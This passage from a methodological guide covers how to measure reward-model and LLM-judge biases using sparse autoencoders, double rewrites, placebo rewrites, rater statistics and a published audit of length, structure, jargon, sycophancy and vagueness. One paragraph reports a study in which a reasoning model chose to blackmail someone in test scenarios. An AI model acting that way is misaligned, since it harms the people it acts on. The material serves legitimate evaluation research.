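These checks all compare texts, so they find only the differences that someone thought to look for. An experimenter with access to the reward model's internals can also check which differences affected the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a web address or a repeated phrase.

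Researchers who have used sparse autoencoders on reward models point out that an edit meant to remove length can also remove the punctuation at the end of the sentence. Suppose someone cuts the last ten words of an answer, along with the full stop, and the score falls by 0.5. The word count would show only the intended change, but comparing the features in the two versions might show that one for closing punctuation was no longer active. The experimenter could then restore the full stop and score the answer again. If the score were now only 0.2 below the original, the other 0.3 points would have been due to punctuation.

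The method has several limits. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's state only approximately, usually at a single layer. A property may be spread over many features or have none of its own, and people have to guess what each feature means from the texts that activate it. In experiments on a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, switching off the features for web addresses closed only part of the score gap between answers with and without web addresses. Features also can't show whether a claim is true. If a rewriter changes a date and the reward model is insensitive to the change, the features may hardly move, but a human rater could still notice the mistake.

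Wang and colleagues looked for biases through such features early in their project and had less success, but they still consider the approach worth studying. For checking edits, it is probably most useful when two rewriters disagree and nobody can see why.

### Edits that nobody would write

An edit can pass every check on its content and still produce text that no person or model would write. Triple spacing is an obvious example, and other cases come from following a minimal instruction too literally. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a negative film review positive, the new review called the film the best but still said the reviewer had kindly given it a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o had left the rating alone, as instructed, so the review contradicted itself. The score this review receives may reflect the contradiction as well as the sentiment.

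Statisticians have a related requirement called overlap. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how readers would react to edited posts but had reactions only to the originals, so their method requires the edited posts to resemble the kinds of text in the original data. A reward model can score any text directly, so an experimenter doesn't need to predict the score of a strange edit. Overlap still matters when someone uses the result to draw conclusions about ordinary responses, because the reward model may score unfamiliar text differently.

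It also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a language model receives rewards only for responses it produces. If it never puts three spaces between words, it never receives the bonus for doing so and cannot learn the habit. Wang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, a trained model may not pick up some of the biases they found. They still think the biases are worth finding, because it is hard to predict which odd behaviours will appear during training.

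Evidence that unnatural edits can mislead comes from a different setting, models that write out their reasoning before they act. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning in test scenarios where it could blackmail someone. Sentences they wrote by hand, or copied from another model or another run, barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. They also had the model itself generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether.

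The comparison with reward models is loose. A reasoning model continues writing after the edit, so it can ignore or overrule a sentence that doesn't fit, whereas a reward model just scores the text. Unnatural edits might therefore make effects on a reward model look too large as easily as too small. But sampling and selecting could still be useful for writing edits. To add a hedge, an experimenter could keep the response up to the sentence in question, have the model that wrote it generate that sentence 50 times, and pick a version that hedges the same claim. The model might have written the new sentence itself, and the text before it would stay the same. The method fails if none of the 50 versions contains a hedge, but that would suggest that the model rarely hedges there.

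## Correcting for unintended changes by rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each response twice to cancel the effects of the model's tidying. They then compare the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing one with the original. They presented the method, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

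### The procedure

Let Re(y, w) be the text that a language model returns when its instruction is to rewrite y so that the factor is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a response y that has the factor, the model first removes the factor and then adds it back. The estimated effect for that response is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacks the factor, the model adds it and then removes it:

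R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of the first formula over the n₁ responses that have the factor estimates the ATT, and the average of the second over the n₀ responses that lack it estimates the ATU. The effect over all responses is

n₁/(n₀ + n₁) × ATT + n₀/(n₀ + n₁) × ATU.

If 300 responses have the factor and 700 lack it, an ATT of 0.2 and an ATU of 0.6 give an overall effect of 0.48.

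In an example from Reber and colleagues, the factor is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should make no difference to its quality. A review that begins with a vowel and contains typos scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrites that version to begin with a vowel again, it doesn't put the typos back, so the score stays at −5.6.

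- One rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Two rewrites: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The comparison with one rewrite blames the vowel for the typos. With two rewrites, neither of the compared versions has any typos.

The method also works with an LLM judge that compares responses directly. The experimenter shows the judge the two rewrites and records which one it prefers.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response into the factor w and two sets of other properties, z and e. The set z contains the properties that rewriting never alters, such as the topic or language, and e contains those it may alter by accident, such as spelling and punctuation. Their proof requires two assumptions.

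One assumption is that, for a given prompt, the score has the additive form A(w, z) + B(e), so a typo lowers the score by the same number of points whether or not the factor is present.

The other assumption is that errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Every rewrite replaces e with a random draw from the same distribution, whether the model is adding or removing the factor. The distribution depends on the rewriting model, so an experimenter should use the same model and settings for both rewrites.

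Let e₁ and e₂ be the accidental properties of the first and second rewrites. For a response that has the factor, the scores are then:

- Second rewrite: A(1, z) + B(e₂)
- First rewrite: A(0, z) + B(e₁)
- Difference: A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(e₂) − B(e₁)

Since e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, B(e₂) − B(e₁) averages to zero, which leaves the effect of the factor. A comparison between the original and one rewrite contains B(e₀) − B(e₁) instead, where e₀ stands for the accidental properties of the original. This term doesn't average to zero if people make more typos than GPT-4o does. In the example, it equals −2.0.

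The errors cancel on average but not in every pair. The second rewrite also adds random variation, so the method needs many responses. The typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it.

### How well the method worked

To test the method where the right answer was known, Reber and colleagues made typos more common in film reviews that begin with a vowel. The true effect of the vowel should be close to zero. They print a random selection of the results, scored by an open reward model called ArmoRM, which uses a different scale from the example above. Four of the printed reviews begin with a vowel:

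| Start of the original | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect with one rewrite | Effect with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that you aer asked" | 0.0642 | 0.0961 | 0.0950 | −0.0319 | −0.0011 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes" | 0.0789 | 0.1091 | 0.1100 | −0.0302 | +0.0009 |
| "I would have enjoyed this moive" | 0.0520 | 0.0618 | 0.0620 | −0.0098 | +0.0002 |
| "In the tilte I write" | 0.0516 | 0.0520 | 0.0524 | −0.0003 | +0.0004 |

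In the third review, GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first sentence and left the rest full of them. The second rewrite kept those remaining typos, so its errors were not the fresh random draw that the proof assumes. The errors still cancelled, because cancellation only requires B(e₁) and B(e₂) to be equal on average.

Two of the four edits failed because the text still began with a vowel. GPT-4o changed "Up until" to "Until" and "In the tilte" to "In the title". Failed edits shrink the measured effect, so a result near zero is weak evidence of no effect until the experimenter has checked that the edits worked.

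In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier. It scores how positive a film review is, so length should have almost no effect. They drew samples in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short. They give the sample size as 9,374 reviews, although their table of counts totals about 9,150. The difference between the average scores of long and short reviews grew with the correlation, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

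They ran a similar test of helpfulness on 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset with human ratings for several qualities, and made the helpful responses increasingly complex. The simple difference in averages grew again, while the estimates from one and two rewrites stayed nearly constant, with two rewrites giving the steadier estimate. However, nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, and an estimate that was always too low by the same amount would look just as stable.

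On real reward models, rewriting twice often gave very different results from comparing averages. One of the models, OffsetBias, was meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that the correction removed the remaining length bias, which comparing averages had overstated, but introduced a penalty for complex writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same method to audit five factors.

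The second rewrite also changes the results in practice. Reber and colleagues print eight random answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations that people wrote on Reddit, along with the ArmoRM scores after GPT-4o changed their length. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.019. With two, it scores higher in five, and the average difference falls to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to show whether ArmoRM favours length, but the full dataset also gave very different estimates for one and two rewrites.

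### When the second rewrite cannot undo the first

Rewriting twice works best for changes that happen once and then stay, such as typo correction, where the first rewrite leaves no typos for the second to correct. In one edit for sentiment, the original response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was supposed to make this question more positive but explained the Task Rabbit service instead, and its second rewrite explained the service too. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would have mixed the effect of the explanation with the effect of sentiment.

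Other changes depend on the direction of the edit. Shortening a response can delete facts, and lengthening it again may only add padding. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for every fact, subtracts 1 point if there are typos and ignores length, so the true effect of length is zero. Suppose also that the rewriter corrects typos, loses facts when it shortens, and adds none when it lengthens:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect with one rewrite | Effect with two |
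|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long original | 5 facts, typos: 4 points | Shorter, 3 facts: 3 points | Longer, 3 facts: 3 points | +1 | 0 |
| Short original | 3 facts, typos: 2 points | Longer, 3 facts: 3 points | Shorter, 2 facts: 2 points | +1 | +1 |

For the long original, rewriting twice gives the right answer because the lost facts are missing from both versions being compared. For the short original, the method removes the error from the typos but adds another because GPT-4o deleted a fact in the second rewrite. The method compares the texts before and after the second edit, so anything this edit changes in only one direction stays in the estimate.

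The loss is more serious when the deleted content is part of the factor itself. Two examples from the helpfulness experiment show this:

| | Original | Less helpful rewrite | More helpful second rewrite | Effect with one rewrite | Effect with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit songs of the early 2000s | Names five songs: 0.102 | Names none: 0.059 | Friendlier, still names none: 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
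| Summary of a conversation about anxiety treatment | Describes the options: 0.164 | "There are pills and talking.": 0.047 | Asks what help the user needs: 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o removed the five songs in the first rewrite and didn't restore them in the second, so comparing the two rewrites measures the value of a friendly tone instead of the list. Seven of the eight random HelpSteer excerpts that Reber and colleagues print for helpfulness began as helpful responses. For those seven, one rewrite gives an average effect of +0.038 and two give almost exactly zero. Helpfulness probably affects ArmoRM's scores, and the second rewrites failed to restore it.

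Part of the problem is that GPT-4o was never given the user's question in these experiments. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that this could matter for complex factors like helpfulness. If GPT-4o had been given the question, it could have named some hit songs, though perhaps not the same ones.

The second rewrite can also overshoot the original length. One ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching has about 70 words. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 115 and then shortened it to about 55. One rewrite gives an effect of +0.013 and two give −0.011, but the second comparison covers a much larger difference in length.

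The sentiment classifier could not have exposed any of these failures, because a review can lose half its facts and remain just as positive. The vowel test also avoids the problem, because changing the first word rarely requires deleting anything. A stricter test would use an artificial scorer that counts facts from a known list and ignores length. Any length effect the method then measured would be an error.

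Errors might also differ between the two rewrites because the effects of the rewriter's habits build up gradually. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), a range of language models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row, and the paraphrases settled into a small set of recurring versions. This supports the idea that a model pulls different texts towards its own style, but if this takes several rounds, the second rewrite will be closer to that style than the first. An experimenter can check by rewriting a sample four times and comparing the effect between the first and second rewrites with the effect between the third and fourth. If the two effects differ, the errors are still changing from one rewrite to the next.

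Additivity can also fail. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1 point for a hedge in polished prose but nothing for a hedge in casual prose, and all the originals are casual. The true effect in this dataset is zero, but GPT-4o polishes both rewrites, so the double rewrite gives −1, the effect in polished prose. This is more of a concern for film reviews and Reddit answers than for chatbot responses, which already resemble the rewriter's style.

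### Placebo rewrites

A placebo rewrite separates the effect of changing the target factor from the effect of rewriting the text at all, much as a placebo in a drug trial separates the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. The model rewrites the text but leaves the target factor unchanged, and the experimenter checks whether the real edit has a larger effect.

Yang and colleagues show why this matters for edits to prompts. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis, and swapped the gender. As a placebo, they paraphrased one sentence, changing about as many tokens. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the placebo, the first figure would have looked like gender bias. A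 larger version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference.

The placebo has to change as much of the text as the real edit does. When Yang and colleagues had a paraphrase change 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of altered answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A heavy edit would therefore look influential next to a light placebo just because it changed more tokens. So they measured the share of tokens the real edit changed and gave the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of it.

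They then repeated part of the MedPerturb study, which had reported that language models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the placebo. All five tested colourful language, such as exclamations and "really", on the smaller of two models.

Their results for uncertain language are more relevant to hedging. Adding phrases like "maybe" and "I think" to the patient's description changed the models' answers more than repeating the same question did, but not significantly more than paraphrasing did. Such large edits were often poorly matched with placebos. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a placebo within the intended range, and the rest had one that was too small. A placebo that is too small makes it easier for the real edit to show a larger effect, so the mismatch can't explain the lack of a significant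 difference. But with only 100 patient descriptions, the tests could have missed a modest effect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the placebo effect too large.

The method can detect small effects given enough data. Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. Few answers changed, because the models were usually confident, but the shift was consistent.

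This result depended on measuring the direction of the change. Suppose a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 1 point and lowers the other half by 1, while the real edit raises every score by 0.5. The paraphrase changes each score more, but its average effect is zero, while the real edit's is +0.5. Most of Yang and colleagues' tests compare only the size of the changes, so their null results don't rule out a small, consistent shift.

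### Using placebos on responses

The argument carries over from prompts to responses with one important change. Paraphrasing a medical question shouldn't alter the correct answer, so any effect of the paraphrase is unwanted sensitivity. But wording is part of the quality of a response, and a clearer paraphrase may deserve a higher score. The experimenter should therefore keep the direction of the placebo's effect and subtract it. If P(y) is the placebo rewrite of a response that lacks the factor, the calculation is

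[R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y)] − [R(x, P(y)) − R(x, y)] = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, P(y)).

The original's score cancels out, so the experimenter only needs to compare the edited version with the placebo. For a response that has the factor, the estimated effect is R(x, P(y)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)). If the placebo in the typo example also corrected the spelling and scored −5.6, the estimated effect of the vowel would again be zero.

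*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies the same subtraction to an LLM judge that compares research proposals. The judge sees each clean proposal next to a version with a subtle defect, and also next to a harmless "sham" rewrite of the same field. The adjusted preference is

P(clean version wins | defect) − P(clean version wins | sham).

Before the formula was applied, a test measured whether the sham itself affected the judge. For each of three kinds of defect, the judge compared 20 clean proposals with their shams in both orders and declared a tie all 40 times. A reward model gives exact scores, which would rarely tie, so the same test on a reward model should measure the average change in score.

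A placebo instruction needs to be written as carefully as a real one. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of how reward models respond to 28 kinds of altered input, includes a simple one, an instruction to paraphrase the text in the same style with completely the same meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of LLM judges, uses stricter rules for its control edits to scientific sentences. The rewriter may make only one specified surface change, may not add or remove facts, and must keep the length within a set tolerance. Another model then checks the result. The rewriting, checking and judging models come from three different families, so that no model assesses output from its own family.

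For a hedging experiment, the placebo rewrite should also keep every hedge. If a model paraphrases "may cause drowsiness" as "causes drowsiness", it has changed the amount of hedging, and subtracting the placebo's effect would remove part of the effect being measured.

### Choosing between the two safeguards

Double rewrites and placebos both remove the effects of general tidying, but they handle other changes differently:

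| What the rewriter does | One rewrite | Double rewrite | Comparison with a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects typos in every rewrite | Error | Cancels | Cancels |
| Drops facts when it shortens a long original | Error | Cancels, if lengthening adds no facts | Error |
| Drops facts when it shortens a response that it has just lengthened | Doesn't arise | Error | Doesn't arise |
| Removes content that makes up the factor, such as the five songs, and can't restore it | No error | Effect too small | No error |
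| Adds an apology along with a hedge | Error | Error, unless the apology remains after the hedge is gone | Error |

Neither method reliably removes a change that accompanies the factor, such as the apology. The experimenter has to prevent it through the wording of the instruction or catch it when checking the edits. Editing only the relevant passages, as He and colleagues do, leaves fewer unintended changes for either method to correct.

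For helpfulness and other factors that consist largely of content, a placebo is usually better because nothing has to be restored. For length, if the rewriter lengthens text by padding it, a double rewrite works better for long originals and a placebo for short ones. If the rewriter adds facts instead, the length estimate from either method will include some of the value of those facts. Edits to hedging and format usually delete little that a second edit can't restore, so either method should work.

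Each method needs two rewrites per response, but using both takes only three because they share the first edit. When the original response lacks the factor, one method subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first edit's score, and the other subtracts the placebo's score. The second rewrite and the placebo both lack the factor and should have the same content as the original, so they should score about the same. If they don't, the experimenter can read the pairs with the largest gaps to see what the rewriter lost or added.

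## Collecting judgements and calculating the effect

An experimenter can show the edited pairs to human raters, an LLM judge or a reward model, depending on whose preferences the experiment is about.

### What each source of judgement can show

A reward model's scores show which edits would earn a language model more reward in training. They take little compute to produce, and the same text normally gets the same score every time. An LLM judge's choices matter when a developer uses that judge to label training data or rank chatbots, but neither these choices nor a reward model's scores show what people want.

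To learn what people want, the experimenter has to ask raters to compare the edited versions. The dataset's existing labels can't replace these comparisons, because raters gave them to the original answers. Suppose a rater preferred answer A to answer B, and the experimenter then removes A's hedges. The old label doesn't show whether the rater would prefer A with or without its hedges, or whether the edited A would still beat B.

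Developers often use LLM judges in place of human raters, sometimes several at once, but extra judges add less information than extra people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli) tested nine judges from seven model families on three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. The judges' errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may be different for preferences. An experimenter can check how much the judges' errors overlap on preferences by having people rate a sample of the same edited pairs.

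### The judging procedure

Raters should see the versions in random order, and an LLM judge can compare each pair in both orders. If a judge doesn't care about length but picks the first response 70% of the time, the longer version will win 70% of comparisons when it always comes first. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used both orders and combined the probabilities that the judge assigned to each version and to a tie.

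Raters should not know the purpose of the comparison, so the instructions should ask which response is better without mentioning length, layout or tone. Mixing the edited pairs with ordinary ones makes it harder for raters to notice that only one property changes.

**Raters should have the option of a tie.** They may have no preference between two versions with the same content, and a forced choice would hide that. Offering the option may not be enough for LLM judges. Tripathi and colleagues showed four open models pairs of responses that both followed all the formatting instructions, and asked which followed them better. The models called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two responses got the same score 85% to 93% of the time. A tie can count as half a win for each version, but the number of ties should also appear in the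 results, because 50 wins each and 100 ties both give an average of 50%.

**It is better to collect several judgements per pair and keep them all.** Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that very different splits among raters can produce the same majority label. Majority votes also exaggerate preferences. If 60% of people prefer the shorter version of every pair, the majority of three raters will choose it on 64.8% of pairs, and the majority of five on 68.3%. The share of individual votes for it averages 60% with any number of raters.

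**The results should be analysed by prompt.** If an experimenter edits four responses to each of 50 prompts, and the results for any two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs contain only as much information as 80 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an average, up to three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions. For edited pairs, the experimenter would draw 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keep all four pairs for each, and recalculate the result. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

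Judgements by the same rater are also related. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. Limiting how many pairs each person judges reduces the problem.

### More pairs or more raters

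With money for 300 judgements, an experimenter could have three raters judge each of 100 pairs or one rater judge each of 300. Miller gives a formula for repeated answers from a language model that also applies to raters. If n is the number of pairs and K the number of raters per pair, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance between pairs and W is the average variance between votes on the same pair. In Miller's example, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Three raters on 100 pairs would then give a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and one rater on 300 pairs would give 2.9. For an average preference, new pairs are the better purchase.

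An experimenter who wants to know what people prefer on each individual pair needs more raters per pair. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using five datasets of human ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item. Extra raters helped most with measures that used the full spread of opinion.

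### Skew, miscalibration and mean score difference

For pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the factor minus its score for the other version. Let Mᵢ equal 1 if Δᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ equal 1 if most raters prefer the version with more of the factor and 0 otherwise. For N pairs:

- Skew = (1/N) Σ Mᵢ
- Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |Mᵢ − Hᵢ|
- Mean score difference = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

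Replacing Mᵢ with Hᵢ in the formula for skew gives the raters' own skew, which Bharadwaj and colleagues use as the standard for a reward model. If raters prefer the longer version in 34% of pairs, the reward model should too, so a skew of 50% would count as a bias towards length.

Skew ignores the size of each difference, so it can disagree with the mean. If the longer version scores 0.1 points higher in 90 pairs and 2 points lower in the other 10, the skew is 90% but the mean difference is −0.11. A developer would want to know both, because the edit usually raises the score slightly but occasionally lowers it a lot. The mean also depends on each reward model's scale, so comparing means across models requires dividing each one by something like the standard deviation of that model's scores for ordinary responses.

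Equal skews don't imply agreement either. If raters and a reward model each prefer the longer version on half of the pairs, but on opposite halves, both skews are 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

Miscalibration also includes noise from the raters. On a pair where 60% of people prefer the shorter version, the majority of a three-person panel will choose the longer one about 35% of the time. A reward model that always chose the more popular version would have a miscalibration of about 35% on such pairs. The experimenter can see how much of a result is noise by comparing two panels' majority votes.

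### How many pairs an experiment needs

For a skew of 60% on 100 independent pairs, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 50% to 70%. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no preference to a strong one.

To plan an experiment, the calculation runs the other way. Detecting a true skew p against 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, requires about

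n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent pairs. For a skew of 55%, n is about 780. For 60% it is about 190, so an experiment with 100 pairs would detect a true skew of 60% only about half the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does a similar calculation for the difference between two percentages.

Estimating a mean score difference often takes fewer pairs, because the two versions in a pair share most of their text and get similar scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 within each set of versions. Comparing 100 longer responses with 100 unrelated shorter ones gives a standard error of 0.42 for the mean difference. With 100 edited pairs whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.13.

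Testing many factors and models also increases the risk of false alarms. Five factors and seven models give 35 skews, and if every true skew were 50%, nearly two would look significant by chance on average. *evalci* corrects for this across all comparisons, including any the experimenter might be tempted to leave out.

### The audit in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026), Bharadwaj and colleagues audited five factors, using 100 queries for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is "just lazy". The vagueness queries were about research on language technology.

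GPT-4o answered each query and made the pair by double rewriting. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is presumably a misprint, so the real instruction is unknown.

Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them. Three people also judged each pair, could call a tie and had to explain their choice. The vagueness queries required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged all 100 pairs, and they knew what the experiment was testing. For the other four factors, the raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and each could judge at most three pairs per factor. They were told to pay close attention to "content and formatting", which may have increased their preference for structure.

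The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Across the five factors, their miscalibration averaged 39.4%, and their skew differed from the raters' by an average of 20.5 points.

The length result is much stronger evidence that reward models and raters differ than that reward models prefer length. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but only 89 pairs had a clear majority among the raters. The paper's margins of error match that number, which puts the 95% interval at about 50% to 70%. Averaging over four reward models may narrow it a little, but they all scored the same pairs. Raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, a gap of 26 points. Even if the reward models and the raters disagreed as often as those two percentages allow, the interval for the gap would run from about 7 to 46 points.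 The reward models may have had no preference for length as such, but they lacked the raters' preference for brevity. Jargon shows the same pattern, with 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for raters.

Structure had the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, 12.6%, because raters also chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs. A rule that always chose the structured version would have disagreed with raters on only about 10% of pairs, so the low miscalibration isn't evidence that the reward models could identify when structure helps.

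For sycophancy, the reward models and the raters had similar skews, but miscalibration was 40.6%. Raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would have by choosing at random. The LLM judges chose it much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear majority and gave the others an agreement rate, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The number of unanimous votes follows from those rates:

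| Factor | Pairs with a majority | Agreement rate | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 56 |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 40 |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 19 |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 14 |

The raters were unanimous on 16% of the length pairs, whereas three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25%, or somewhat fewer if they sometimes called ties. The raters' average preference for shorter answers is statistically clear, but the majority choice on a single pair poorly predicts what other people would choose. The reward models' miscalibration on length and sycophancy therefore probably overstates how often they disagree with people in general.

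Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each choice and the difference in the factor between the two versions. The average correlation over the five factors was −0.12 for raters and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the factors as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of the raters', but it is just as important that raters, on average, slightly disfavoured the factors while the reward model favoured them. The raters' average combines a strong preference for structure with a strong dislike of jargon.

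### The comparison with training data

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs. When only one contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with about 90% for structure in the edited pairs. The correlations for length, vagueness and sycophancy were about the same in both sets. They suggest that raters may notice a factor more when it is the only difference between two responses.

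A simpler possible explanation is that most of the choices in the training data came from models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who built the collection, report in *Skywork-Reward* that 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs in its first version, or 17%, had human labels. GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled the other 59,539. The audit used the second version, which removed about 5,000 of ArmoRM's pairs, so the human share was only slightly larger. People had rated the helpfulness of individual responses or marked prompts as harmful and responses as refusals, and Liu and colleagues turned those labels into pairs, so even the human labels didn't come from direct comparisons.

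The 65.5% figure therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. The topics differ too, because about half of the pairs ArmoRM labelled were about mathematics. The reward models could still have learned to favour jargon and lists from this data, because training works the same way whoever supplied the labels. But the comparison doesn't show that the reward models exaggerated a human preference, or that isolating a factor changed how raters judged it.

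### Side-by-side comparison and ordinary use

Most chatbot users see one response at a time. Someone who reads a 300-word answer may never wonder whether 150 words would have been enough, but a rater who sees both versions will almost certainly notice the difference.

Psychologists have studied this problem with other kinds of choices. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes a tendency to give more weight to attributes that are easier to evaluate, and seeing two options together provides a reference point that makes some of them easier to evaluate. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people rated how likely they were to buy sweets from two students who were raising money. People who saw both students gave higher ratings to the one farther from the goal (5.90 against 4.73). When each person saw only one student, the student closer to the goal received higher ratings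 (5.78 against 5.33).

Showing people both options can shrink the difference between their ratings as well as enlarge it. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated an older experiment in which people evaluated two candidates. The average ratings differed by 0.47 standard deviations when each person saw only one candidate, and by 0.05, which was not statistically significant, when people saw both. A side-by-side test of hedging could therefore overstate or understate its effect on someone who reads a single answer.

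LLM judges' preferences also depend on whether they compare responses side by side or score them separately. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses and had a language model rewrite the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time in side-by-side comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored responses separately. The study had no placebo rewrite, so general improvements may have caused some of the switches. But the judges saw the same rewrites under both methods, so the edits alone can't explain the gap. Separate scores may also miss small differences in quality that a direct comparison would reveal.

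Side-by-side judgements are the right choice for predicting the labels in a preference dataset, because raters usually produce those labels by comparing two responses. To learn how an edit affects ordinary users, an experimenter can randomly assign each rater one version and compare the average ratings. This takes many more judgements, because differences between raters no longer cancel out. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 390 independent ratings of each version.

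## Editing length

Repeating points and adding facts both lengthen an answer, but they can affect its score differently. An experimenter who edits length therefore needs to count both words and claims, which are statements that could be true or false on their own.

### Three edits to one answer

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale, and a chatbot gives a 20-word answer that makes three claims. An editor can change its length in three ways:

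| Version | Text | Words | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bread goes stale because its starch crystallises. Freezing the loaf slows this process. Toasting a stale slice partly reverses it. | 20 | 3 |
| Words added | The reason that bread goes stale is that the starch in the bread crystallises. If you freeze the loaf, then freezing it slows this process down. If you toast a stale slice, then toasting the slice partly reverses the process. | 40 | 3 |
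| Claims added | Bread goes stale because its starch crystallises. Freezing the loaf slows this process. Toasting a stale slice partly reverses it. Refrigeration speeds staling up. Sliced loaves dry out faster than whole ones. Sourdough bread keeps longer than ordinary white bread. | 40 | 6 |
| Claim deleted | Bread goes stale because its starch crystallises. Freezing the loaf slows this process. | 13 | 2 |

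The two 40-word versions are equally long, so if a reward model scores the one with six claims higher, the difference can't be due to length.

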